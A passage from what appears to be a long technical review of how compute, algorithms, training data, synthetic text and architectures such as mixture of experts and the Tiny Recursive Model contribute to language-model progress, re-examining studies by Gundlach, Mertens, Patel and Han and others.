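The total is also still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers, untested innovations or an error in the exponents could account for the difference. They did not test different datasets, and Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that progress in pretraining comes mostly from data. Epoch AI's newsletter described the evidence for scale dependence as substantial but not decisive, because it relies on extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) called the evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments this small.

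### Why the measured rate depends on the reference model

Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with ten times the compute of the last, and change nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture of experts over an ordinary transformer at 2-fold at every scale, so the series shows no algorithmic progress against that baseline. But the gain over an LSTM more than doubles at each step. If compute follows its historical trend, that gain grows by about 63% a year, even though the developers have introduced no new algorithms.

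This makes it hard to say how much of the historical gain belongs to algorithms. On the fitted curves, for example, the excess loss at 10¹⁷ operations is 2.88 for an LSTM and 2.26 for a transformer. At 10²² operations, the predicted figures are 1.33 and 0.78. Someone who first increases the LSTM's compute and then switches to a transformer would credit compute with 59% of the total improvement, measured on a log scale, while someone who switches first would credit it with 82%. The start and end points are the same, but the shares differ because the transformer makes extra compute more useful, and that joint benefit is credited to whichever change is made second.

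Because the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, developers who train with little compute have benefited much less from them. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over a decade may have been only 20-fold, compared with about 32-fold from hardware under Moore's law. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress of the kind seen so far might also slow.

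*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a less restrictive interpretation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to grow. If they faced a long-term limit on compute, they might look for methods that work better in small runs, as some university labs already do. The experiments compare methods that researchers chose to develop, so they cannot show what researchers would have found under different incentives.

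### Comparing scores across developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark, with scores adjusted for guessing. They fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

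Here y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, so scores level off as they approach 100%. The period effect is the progress that all developers share, the developer effect is one company's lasting advantage, and the model effect is the remaining variation. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

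Dividing the other effects by 0.789 converts them into powers of ten of compute. The effect for the latest period, which is the improvement in shared methods since the earliest period, is 0.692. This is equivalent to using 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

Compute contributed most to progress at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute. Those shares depend on the baseline level of compute, so the change between the two models is more informative. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Higher compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3.

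Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explained 14%, and differences between individual models explained 47%. Compute can account for nearly all of the rise between the two top models because their estimated compute differs about 5,000-fold, while many ordinary models have similar compute and differ mainly in how developers trained them.

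The 5,000-fold figure depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute from LifeArchitect.ai. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute added 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and most of the puzzling negative model effect disappears. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model, and compute was still the largest factor.

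That check overstates DeepSeek-V3's training compute. It uses a figure of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches six times the model's 671 billion parameters times its 14.8 trillion training tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 4 times Llama 2 70B's compute rather than 80 times. Putting the corrected figure into the same equation reduces compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5 of a 1.8-point rise in log-odds. This is only a rough test, because correcting every such model would also change the equation, but it makes the finding about the frontier look less secure.

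*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found a more even split when it measured how quickly consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks with the help of different models. It attributed 56% of the reduction in time to training compute and 44% to algorithmic progress. The 44% is the share left over after subtracting compute's, so it also includes other changes, such as users learning to work with AI.

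### What a developer effect may hide

Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and that Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 60 times as efficiently. The largest difference, about 61-fold, is between Nvidia and the small developers, while the difference between Nvidia and DeepSeek is about 27-fold. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have standard errors nearly as large as the estimates themselves, so they are too imprecise to show much about whether those companies have better methods.

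A developer can have a high developer effect without a secret algorithm, because the calculation counts the compute used to train each model but not the compute used to train a larger teacher model that supplied its data or outputs. The study's best-known efficiency result, a 50-fold fall in the compute major developers needed to score at least 15%, depends on leaving out the teacher's compute. The total fell from 10²³·¹ operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

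Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The retraining took about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 4 billion parameters × 94 billion tokens), which matches the study's figure. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Including that training turns the 50-fold saving into a nearly 6-fold increase, though it is unfair to count all of it toward one small model, because Nvidia can use the original for other purposes. The saving is real for a developer that already has a suitable large model, but it does not show that a developer starting from nothing could reach the same score with a fiftieth of the compute.

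Training data can also resemble the test. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, so a developer that collects or generates many exam-style questions can raise its models' scores more than their general ability. After accounting for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficient on a mathematics benchmark. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had aimed specifically at mathematics, which may explain the larger gap. Such targeting may help someone who needs mathematics, but it is poor evidence of a better general method.

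The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Most of the entries came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, where 770 models derived from only 211 base models, so many share the same pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps before answering. With the ten excluded reasoning models added, frontier progress appeared less dependent on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

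### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker's comparisons seem to be more direct evidence against the importance of compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* gives two examples where it isn't: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found a systematic trend of this kind in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard.

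These examples compare parameter counts. The rule of six operations per parameter per token, applied to the developers' published figures, gives the training compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama-3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
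| Llama-3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters but used nearly twice its training compute. If it does better than BLOOM, more compute may be part of the reason. Aya 23 8B's compute is harder to compare with BLOOM's because its developer, Cohere, appears not to have published the number of pretraining tokens. It would have needed about 8 trillion to equal BLOOM's compute. Its advantage over BLOOM is a real gain in efficiency if it trained on fewer tokens than that, but may come partly from extra compute if it trained on more.

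The comparison with Falcon gives Hooker better support. Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon 180B's compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Llama-3 8B scores 116.3 and Falcon 111.7. Their 90% confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the order is uncertain, but even a tie would mean about a 5-fold gain in compute efficiency within eight months.

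Meta built Llama-3 70B by methods similar to those it used for Llama-3 8B and trained both on the same amount of text. The 70B model used nearly nine times the compute and scored 122.6, about six points more. Better methods let a small model catch up with an older large one, but a larger model still did better.

Parameter counts became a poor guide to training compute as developers trained models on more data than the Chinchilla optimum, a trend that Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* and the newsletter AI Snake Oil describe. Llama 2 70B and Llama-3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta raised the training tokens from 2 trillion to 15 trillion, so compute rose 7.5-fold.

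### The pace of progress since 2024

Frontier models have improved faster since these studies' data ended. The Capabilities Index scores models on an arbitrary scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, only the differences between scores are meaningful, and earlier scores can shift as Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later analysis found a steady rise of 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By June 2026, the highest score was 162.5, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

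The timing suggests that larger pretraining runs don't explain all of the progress. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had the highest estimated compute of any model in the study by Mertens and colleagues and scored 137.6. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. However, reasoning models also use more inference compute.

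The contrast is even sharper for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, it used about the same training compute as GPT-3. It scored 136.8 on the index, close to GPT-4.5, although the lower end of its confidence interval is 127.5. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is even roughly right, GPT-4.5 used thousands of times as much training compute. Longer reasoning at the time of use may have made up for part of that gap, and so may teacher models whose compute isn't included in the count.

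Researchers cannot yet extend the historical split to the leading closed models of 2026 because there are no reliable public estimates of their training compute. Without those estimates, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much of the 14 or 15 points a year comes from larger training runs. Even a figure for total training compute would not settle the question, because developers now spend large amounts on reinforcement learning after pretraining, and there is too little public data on that stage to estimate its growth. Epoch AI's newsletter reported that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and described better data as the likelier explanation.

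## Data: quantity, filtering and synthetic text

Scaling laws measure training data in tokens, without accounting for how useful the text is. A model learns less from a page of spam than from a page of a chemistry textbook, so developers put a lot of work into choosing, cleaning and sometimes writing their training text. Most studies record the benefit as a gain in efficiency.

### From web crawl to training set

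Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) worked out how to build a good training set from about 200 billion of its documents, or 240 trillion tokens. At each step, they compared alternative versions of the data by training models on them with the same architecture and training method. Their main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

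The first step is to extract the main text of each web page from the surrounding code, menus and adverts. Common Crawl supplies text that has already been extracted, and a model trained on it scored 20.7. Models trained on text from two stricter extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5. Li and colleagues chose the program that led to the 24.1 score because it ran eight times faster than the other.

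Simple rules then remove spam and other obvious junk, and deduplication removes text that appears on many sites. Copies waste compute and make a model more likely to memorize its training text. Li and colleagues compared two ways of finding near-copies and got scores within 0.2 points of each other, so they used the one that scales better to very large collections.

The largest gains came from using a classifier to choose among the remaining pages. A small model trained without this step scored 27.5. Keeping the most-linked pages lowered the score to 26.1, while keeping those a language model rated as helpful raised it to 28.6. fastText, a simple program that scores a page by its words and word pairs, did best at 30.2. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half random web pages and half examples of the kind of text they wanted.

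The examples used to train the classifier made a large difference. Larger models scored 35.7 when the classifier was trained to find pages like Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it was trained on answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping the top 20%, which gave a score of 38.7. "High quality" here means text that resembles clear answers to questions, which is also what many benchmarks require. Human judgments of quality were of limited help in finding such text.

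In the last step, mixing, developers often add sources such as Wikipedia, books and code to their web text. Adding them raised the score of C4, an older and less filtered web collection, by 2.2 points but lowered the score of the new collection by 1.2. After strict filtering, the average web page was more useful for these tests than the extra sources.

The finished set has 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the original crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on it scored 63.7% on MMLU, close to Llama-3 8B's 66.2%, with less than a sixth of the compute. Some of that saving arises because Meta trained Llama-3 8B far past the Chinchilla optimum. A closer comparison used two models of the same size, each trained on about 280 billion tokens. The one trained on the new set scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered collection, scored 37.3%. Leaked test questions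 do not seem to explain the result. When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could find and retrained the model, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

Developers now often change the data during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that starts with 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. A second stage, called midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens of the best text together with maths problems, programming tasks and question-and-answer data. A third stage adds long documents.

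The architecture is largely the same as that of the institute's earlier model, OLMo 2, so comparing the two roughly shows the effect of the new data. At 32 billion parameters, the average score rose from 53.9 to 61.9 in maths and from 20.5 to 39.7 in programming, but fell from 75.3 to 74.5 on multiple-choice science questions. The programming score also rose from 8.2 to 21.8 on a benchmark the developers had not run before release. The new data seems to have improved programming beyond the familiar tests, while adding little to skills it did not target.

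### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, and his co-author Han published a direct comparison of better data with better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes, which run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, include the architecture, optimizer and other training settings. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, for which developers used a trained classifier to filter a much larger crawl.

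Patel and Han trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss. Each collection has its own held-out text, so they could not compare losses between collections. Instead, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They then calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each recipe and collection over the 2019 version.

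At 10¹⁹ operations, the change in data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the change in model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores across the combinations. But they measured those scores at one budget, with a single training run for each combination. Measured in compute, the gains overlap. Independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but changing the data and the recipe together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

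The results also depend on the tests. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions. Models trained on The Pile might score higher than the OpenWebText models on a test of legal drafting.

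Their main warning is about scale, because their largest runs used about 1/31,000 of GPT-3's compute. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully, while a large model may be able to learn from a lot of mediocre text without much harm. They did not test synthetic data or text commissioned from experts, and most of their datasets were selected from the same web crawl, which filtering can improve only to a limited extent.

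They also argue that compute efficiency is the wrong way to judge work on models. As training runs grow, calculations become unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle waiting for data. Much architecture research has removed these obstacles, which makes larger amounts of compute usable. For example, a change that stops a run on 100,000 chips from failing would show no gain in a small run, because the small run would not have failed without it.

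### Why the attribution studies disagree

Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain fits the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for most newer transformer components. Neither result shows that algorithms matter little overall. Gundlach and colleagues credited most of their total gain to the transformer itself and to Chinchilla's sizing rule. Patel and Han's comparison leaves out both, because their 2019 recipe is already a transformer and they gave every recipe its best model size. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, which Patel and Han found most important.

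| Study | Evidence | Measure | Better data | Teacher models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published models | Loss | Mixed in with algorithms | Not separated |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training runs | Loss | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mertens and colleagues | Published models | MMLU-Pro | Mixed in with other effects | Compute left out |
| Patel and Han | Small training runs | Ten easy benchmarks | Measured separately | Not tested |

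Better data can improve a model's loss without improving its benchmark scores, or the reverse. A model trained on textbook-like pages may answer exam questions better but predict forum posts worse. Measuring loss can therefore understate the benefit of better data, while benchmark scores can rise because the model has trained on similar questions, without any general improvement.

A large gain from data is also compatible with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that efficiency matters most below the frontier. Among small models with similar compute, a 12-fold gain can determine which is better, but it matters much less between two frontier models whose compute differs 5,000-fold. And if every leading developer filters its text well, filtering raises all their scores without creating gaps between them.

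*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for LLMs falls, all of which give a halving time of six to eight months. Two are for training a model and the third is for running one, so their agreement is a coincidence. The post attributes most of the fall in the compute needed to run a model to distillation.

The known causes together may not account for the highest estimates of efficiency gains. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that a gain of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Patel and Han measured a 15-fold gain over a similar period. Synthetic data, training after pretraining and gains that appear only at scale could explain part of the gap, but the estimate of 10-fold a year could also be too high.

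### Strict filtering and repeated text

A developer who keeps only the best 10% of pages has a tenth as much text, so a large training run repeats the same pages many times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the cost of repetition in about 400 training runs. They trained one model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of new text, and another of the same size on 44 billion tokens repeated four times. The loss was only 0.5% higher with repetition. They summarize the value of repeated text in a formula:

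D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

- D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful.
- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats after the first pass.
- R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate it at about 15.

For a developer with 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens |
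|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |

Repeating the text can never make it worth more than 1.6 trillion new tokens. The formula overestimates the benefit when the text is repeated many times. In some runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training because the model was memorizing the text.

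Repetition can therefore reverse the ranking of two datasets. Goyal and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They filtered 128 million image-caption pairs with a popular method that keeps about 10%. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, average accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the filtered set than with the unfiltered one. After about 450 million, when each filtered pair had appeared around 35 times, the unfiltered set was better.

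They found the same pattern when they varied how strict the filter was. The strictest filters were best in the shortest runs, and the least strict was best in the longest. Language models learn differently and usually make far fewer passes over their data, so the crossover point may be different for text.

The formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off for a language model. Suppose a strict filter leaves 1 trillion tokens and a looser one leaves 5 trillion. In a run of 4 trillion tokens, the strict set needs four passes and is worth 3.7 trillion new tokens, so its text has to be only about 8% more useful per token to be the better choice. In a run of 40 trillion tokens, the strict set is worth 14.9 trillion new tokens and the looser set 33 trillion, so the strictly filtered text has to be 2.2 times as useful. This calculation assumes that good and mediocre text lose value at the same rate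 with repetition, which *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* rejects.

Patel and Han's experiment could hardly have shown this drawback, because under the Chinchilla rule a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even OpenWebText contains. Four passes over Li and colleagues' 3.8 trillion tokens would match Llama 3's 15 trillion, and that much repetition does little harm, but a run of 40 trillion tokens would need more than ten passes.

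Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly when the original text was noisy. Another option is to add Python code, which they found could double the effective amount of data, even for natural-language tasks.

### How much text is left

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold, according to figures in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If both trends continue, developers will run short of new text, but the date is hard to predict. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Yet in 2025 the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout reported training sets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. The limit depends on how strictly developers filter text and how much non-English text, code and synthetic data they accept.

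*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, argues that mixture-of-experts models will bring the data limit closer. It estimates that a model using one in 32 of its experts at a time trains best on about 240 tokens per active parameter. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than the unfiltered crawl that Li and colleagues used. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of the 400 trillion. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need 1,400 trillion.

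These figures come from multiplying several extrapolations. The estimate also relies on repeating very large datasets, but Muennighoff and colleagues tested repetition only on datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A commenter on the post suggested that very large collections may already repeat the same content in different words. Twenty explanations of the same equation count as different text, but the last ten may add little to what a model learned from the first ten.

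Kim and colleagues studied how a developer should train models with almost unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text, in this case only 200 million tokens. With ordinary methods, more parameters or more passes over the text eventually made the loss worse, because the models memorized the text. The researchers fixed this by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages memorization by pulling parameters toward zero during training. Loss then kept improving as models grew.

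Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped even more. Three models of 300 million parameters together did better than the formula predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues suggest that separate models learn different useful patterns from the same text. They estimate that a developer who combined both methods could match the best result from ordinary training with 5.17 times less data. They also trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage, so the extra compute is needed mostly during training.

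*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports further gains from tuning the batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment) and from rearranging the text on every pass. But the best results can require so many sequential adjustments that training takes too long, however many chips a developer has. The largest dataset tested was 3 billion tokens, so it is still unclear how much these methods would help a frontier model.

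*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examines another use for spare compute, an extra stage of training before the model sees ordinary text. It treats this stage as an alternative to strong weight decay and groups of models, two ways to get more from compute after the natural text has run out.

### Synthetic text and the phi models

A developer can also use one model to write training text for another. Microsoft's phi models made the idea well known. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) introduced the first, phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python code. The researchers used GPT-4 to grade a sample of existing code for educational value, then trained a classifier on those grades to select about 6 billion tokens. They added about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5.

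After about eight passes over most of this text, phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%. Phi-1's training took less than 1/200 of StarCoder's compute. However, that comparison leaves out the compute for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and StarCoder was trained on many programming languages, not just Python.

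One objection is that the training data resembled the test. The model solved only 29% of HumanEval before it was trained on the exercises, which, like HumanEval, asked it to complete a short Python function from a description. Gunasekar and colleagues removed more than 40% of the exercises because they looked similar to test problems, and the model retrained on the rest still beat StarCoder. Copied answers are therefore unlikely to explain its score, but the remaining exercises still gave it practice in the test's format.

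Later evidence was mixed. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,000 new arithmetic word problems to match the GSM8K benchmark. Phi models could still solve many of them, but were among the models that tended to do worse than on the original problems, which suggests that their GSM8K scores overstated their ability. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter phi-3 beat Llama-3 8B by 57.9 to 46.3 on a wide set of 53 tasks, so its advantage was not confined to one or two benchmarks, although all 53 were public.

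Microsoft also moved away from very small datasets. It trained phi-3-mini, released in 2024, on 3.3 trillion tokens, several hundred times the number of unique tokens used for phi-1. The phi models are therefore stronger evidence for the value of careful selection and synthetic text than for the idea that a general model needs little data.

Synthetic text can also ease the conflict between quality and quantity. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a 2024 collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that a model generated, mostly by rephrasing web pages or turning them into other forms such as questions and answers. These rewritten pages give a long training run more variety than repeating the originals would.

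A page rewritten by a model mostly contains what was already in the original. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, where a shortage of coverage means that the existing data lacks certain knowledge or skills. A model can easily write another thousand explanations of compound interest, but it will struggle to explain how to operate a factory machine that its training text doesn't cover. Forethought adds that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human writing.

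### Sample efficiency and paid task data

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to become good at something. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argued that sample efficiency has barely improved in recent years. In his view, models have become more capable mainly because companies train them on more and better data, including examples made for particular jobs.

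He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens gets 500,000 times as many as a person. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as data. Including everything a person sees and hears raises Patel's human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which could shrink the gap to a few hundredfold. He replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth receive much less of this information and are just as intelligent. One commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, a post that disputes the gap, believed the brain was much more efficient but still thought the comparison was hard to make precise. A frontier model also learns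 more facts and languages than any person does, so the two totals do not measure the data needed to learn the same things.

Another objection is that larger models learn more from each token, so scale might close the gap. Patel answers with the Chinchilla formula. A model with unlimited parameters has no loss from limited parameters, so it can tolerate more loss from limited data. For Chinchilla, these losses are 0.081 and 0.075 under the revised constants. If the first fell to zero, the second could rise to 0.156 without changing the total, and the model would need about 7 times less text (Patel gets about 10 times less with the original constants). It would still need about 190 billion tokens, nearly a thousand times his estimate for a person.

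Size alone therefore cannot close the gap if the formula holds so far beyond the models used to fit it. Better training methods could change the formula. Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold saving is a small step in that direction, and it came from a dataset about the size of Patel's estimate for a person.

Patel thinks companies make up for poor sample efficiency by buying data. They pay experts, often hundreds for a single skill, to perform tasks, write marking guides and explain their reasoning. Reinforcement learning produces more data, because a model tries a task many times and trains on the attempts that pass a check. Patel also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface but cannot see its training methods, so he takes the short gap as a sign that data matters more than methods. Published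 research and staff who change jobs could also help competitors catch up.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that payments to human experts drive much of the progress. He argues that companies spend much more on researchers, and especially on compute for experiments. He estimates that progress would have been less than 25% slower if each company's spending on human-made examples had stayed at about $100 million a year. He adds that models have improved in mathematics and cybersecurity although Anthropic does not appear to have hired large numbers of experts in those fields to label data. He expects AI systems to do more of the work of producing training data.

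AI companies still spend heavily on data. Epoch AI's newsletter puts data-related costs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions, including the practice environments used for reinforcement learning. It also reports that Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had more than $1 billion in revenue. These totals do not settle the argument, because they combine payments for examples with the cost of building environments, and a small part of a budget can still be essential. Greenblatt's 25% figure is also a judgment rather than a measurement.

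Part of the disagreement is about what counts as data. Greenblatt treats work on filtering as research, because the person who designs a filter needs to understand almost none of the pages. Under that definition, the 12-fold gain Patel and Han measured came from research. The gain came from selecting public text better, without paying experts to write examples. It therefore supports the claim that data matters, but it is little evidence of whether companies have to keep buying more.

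## Architectures and training objectives

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its calculations, and its training objective is the score it is trained to improve. Changing either can affect how capable a model a developer gets from the same compute and text. The switch from LSTMs to transformers probably brought the largest architectural gain so far. Among later designs, mixture of experts adds parameters with little extra calculation per token, and recursive networks add calculation without adding parameters.

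### Mixture of experts

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token:

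1. A small network called a router gives every expert a score for the current token.
2. The layer selects the experts with the highest scores.
3. The selected experts process the token.
4. The layer adds their outputs together, usually giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

The next layer has its own router and experts. The router and experts are trained together, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts. A router can start sending nearly all its input to a few experts, which leaves the others with little to learn from, so developers usually adjust training to spread the input more evenly.

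A current example is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI previewed on 6 October 2026 and released as an open-weight model on 29 October. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes 128 experts, four of which process each token, along with one expert shared by all tokens.

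These figures allow a rough breakdown. Let e be the size of one expert, summed over all layers, and let s be the number of parameters every token uses, including attention and the shared expert.

- Total parameters: s + 128e = 1,050 billion
- Active parameters: s + 4e = 52 billion

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 124e = 998 billion, so e is about 8 billion and s is about 20 billion. Each token uses about 20 billion shared parameters and 32 billion from its four experts, which together make 52 billion, or about 5% of the total. The much smaller model in Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* also uses four of 128 experts and has nearly the same ratio, with 6 billion active parameters out of 119 billion.

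At two operations per active parameter, Large 4 needs about 104 billion operations per token. A dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need 2.1 trillion, or 20 times as many. GPT-3 has a sixth of Large 4's parameters but needs more than three times as many operations per token as Large 4.

The 20-fold saving overstates the efficiency gain, because a mixture-of-experts model is usually worse than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the compute-equivalent gain at only about 2-fold.

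The design does not save memory. Different tokens need different experts, so a machine has to keep all of them in memory. If the router chose at random, 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model takes up about 610 GB even when compressed to roughly 4 bits per parameter, and that Mistral calls for four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips to run it. A dense model of 52 billion parameters would take up about 26 GB at 4 bits and fit on a good laptop. Outside developers have compressed Large 4 to 233 GB, but nobody has published a measure of how much this reduces its quality.

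A mixture-of-experts design also doesn't reduce the amount of training data a model needs. Large 4 uses one in 32 of its experts for each token. At the ratio that *Slowdown After 2028* estimated for such models, it would train best on about 12.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 1 trillion for a dense model of 52 billion parameters under the Chinchilla rule. The estimate is uncertain, but it is plausible that these models need more data, since each expert is trained on only a fraction of the text.

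### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, took the opposite approach with a network of about 7 million parameters that works on the same puzzle over and over. Her Tiny Recursive Model has only two layers. It keeps three things in memory: the question x, its current answer y, and a scratch state z, which holds intermediate results. It then works through a loop:

1. Update z six times, each time using x, y and the previous z.
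2. Update y once, using y and the new z.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until they have run three times.
4. Start another round from the improved y and z, for up to 16 rounds.

Each round applies the network 21 times, so sixteen rounds apply it 336 times, equivalent to 672 layers of calculation using the same parameters. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has reached. The network also learns to predict whether its answer is correct, which lets training move on early from puzzles it has solved.

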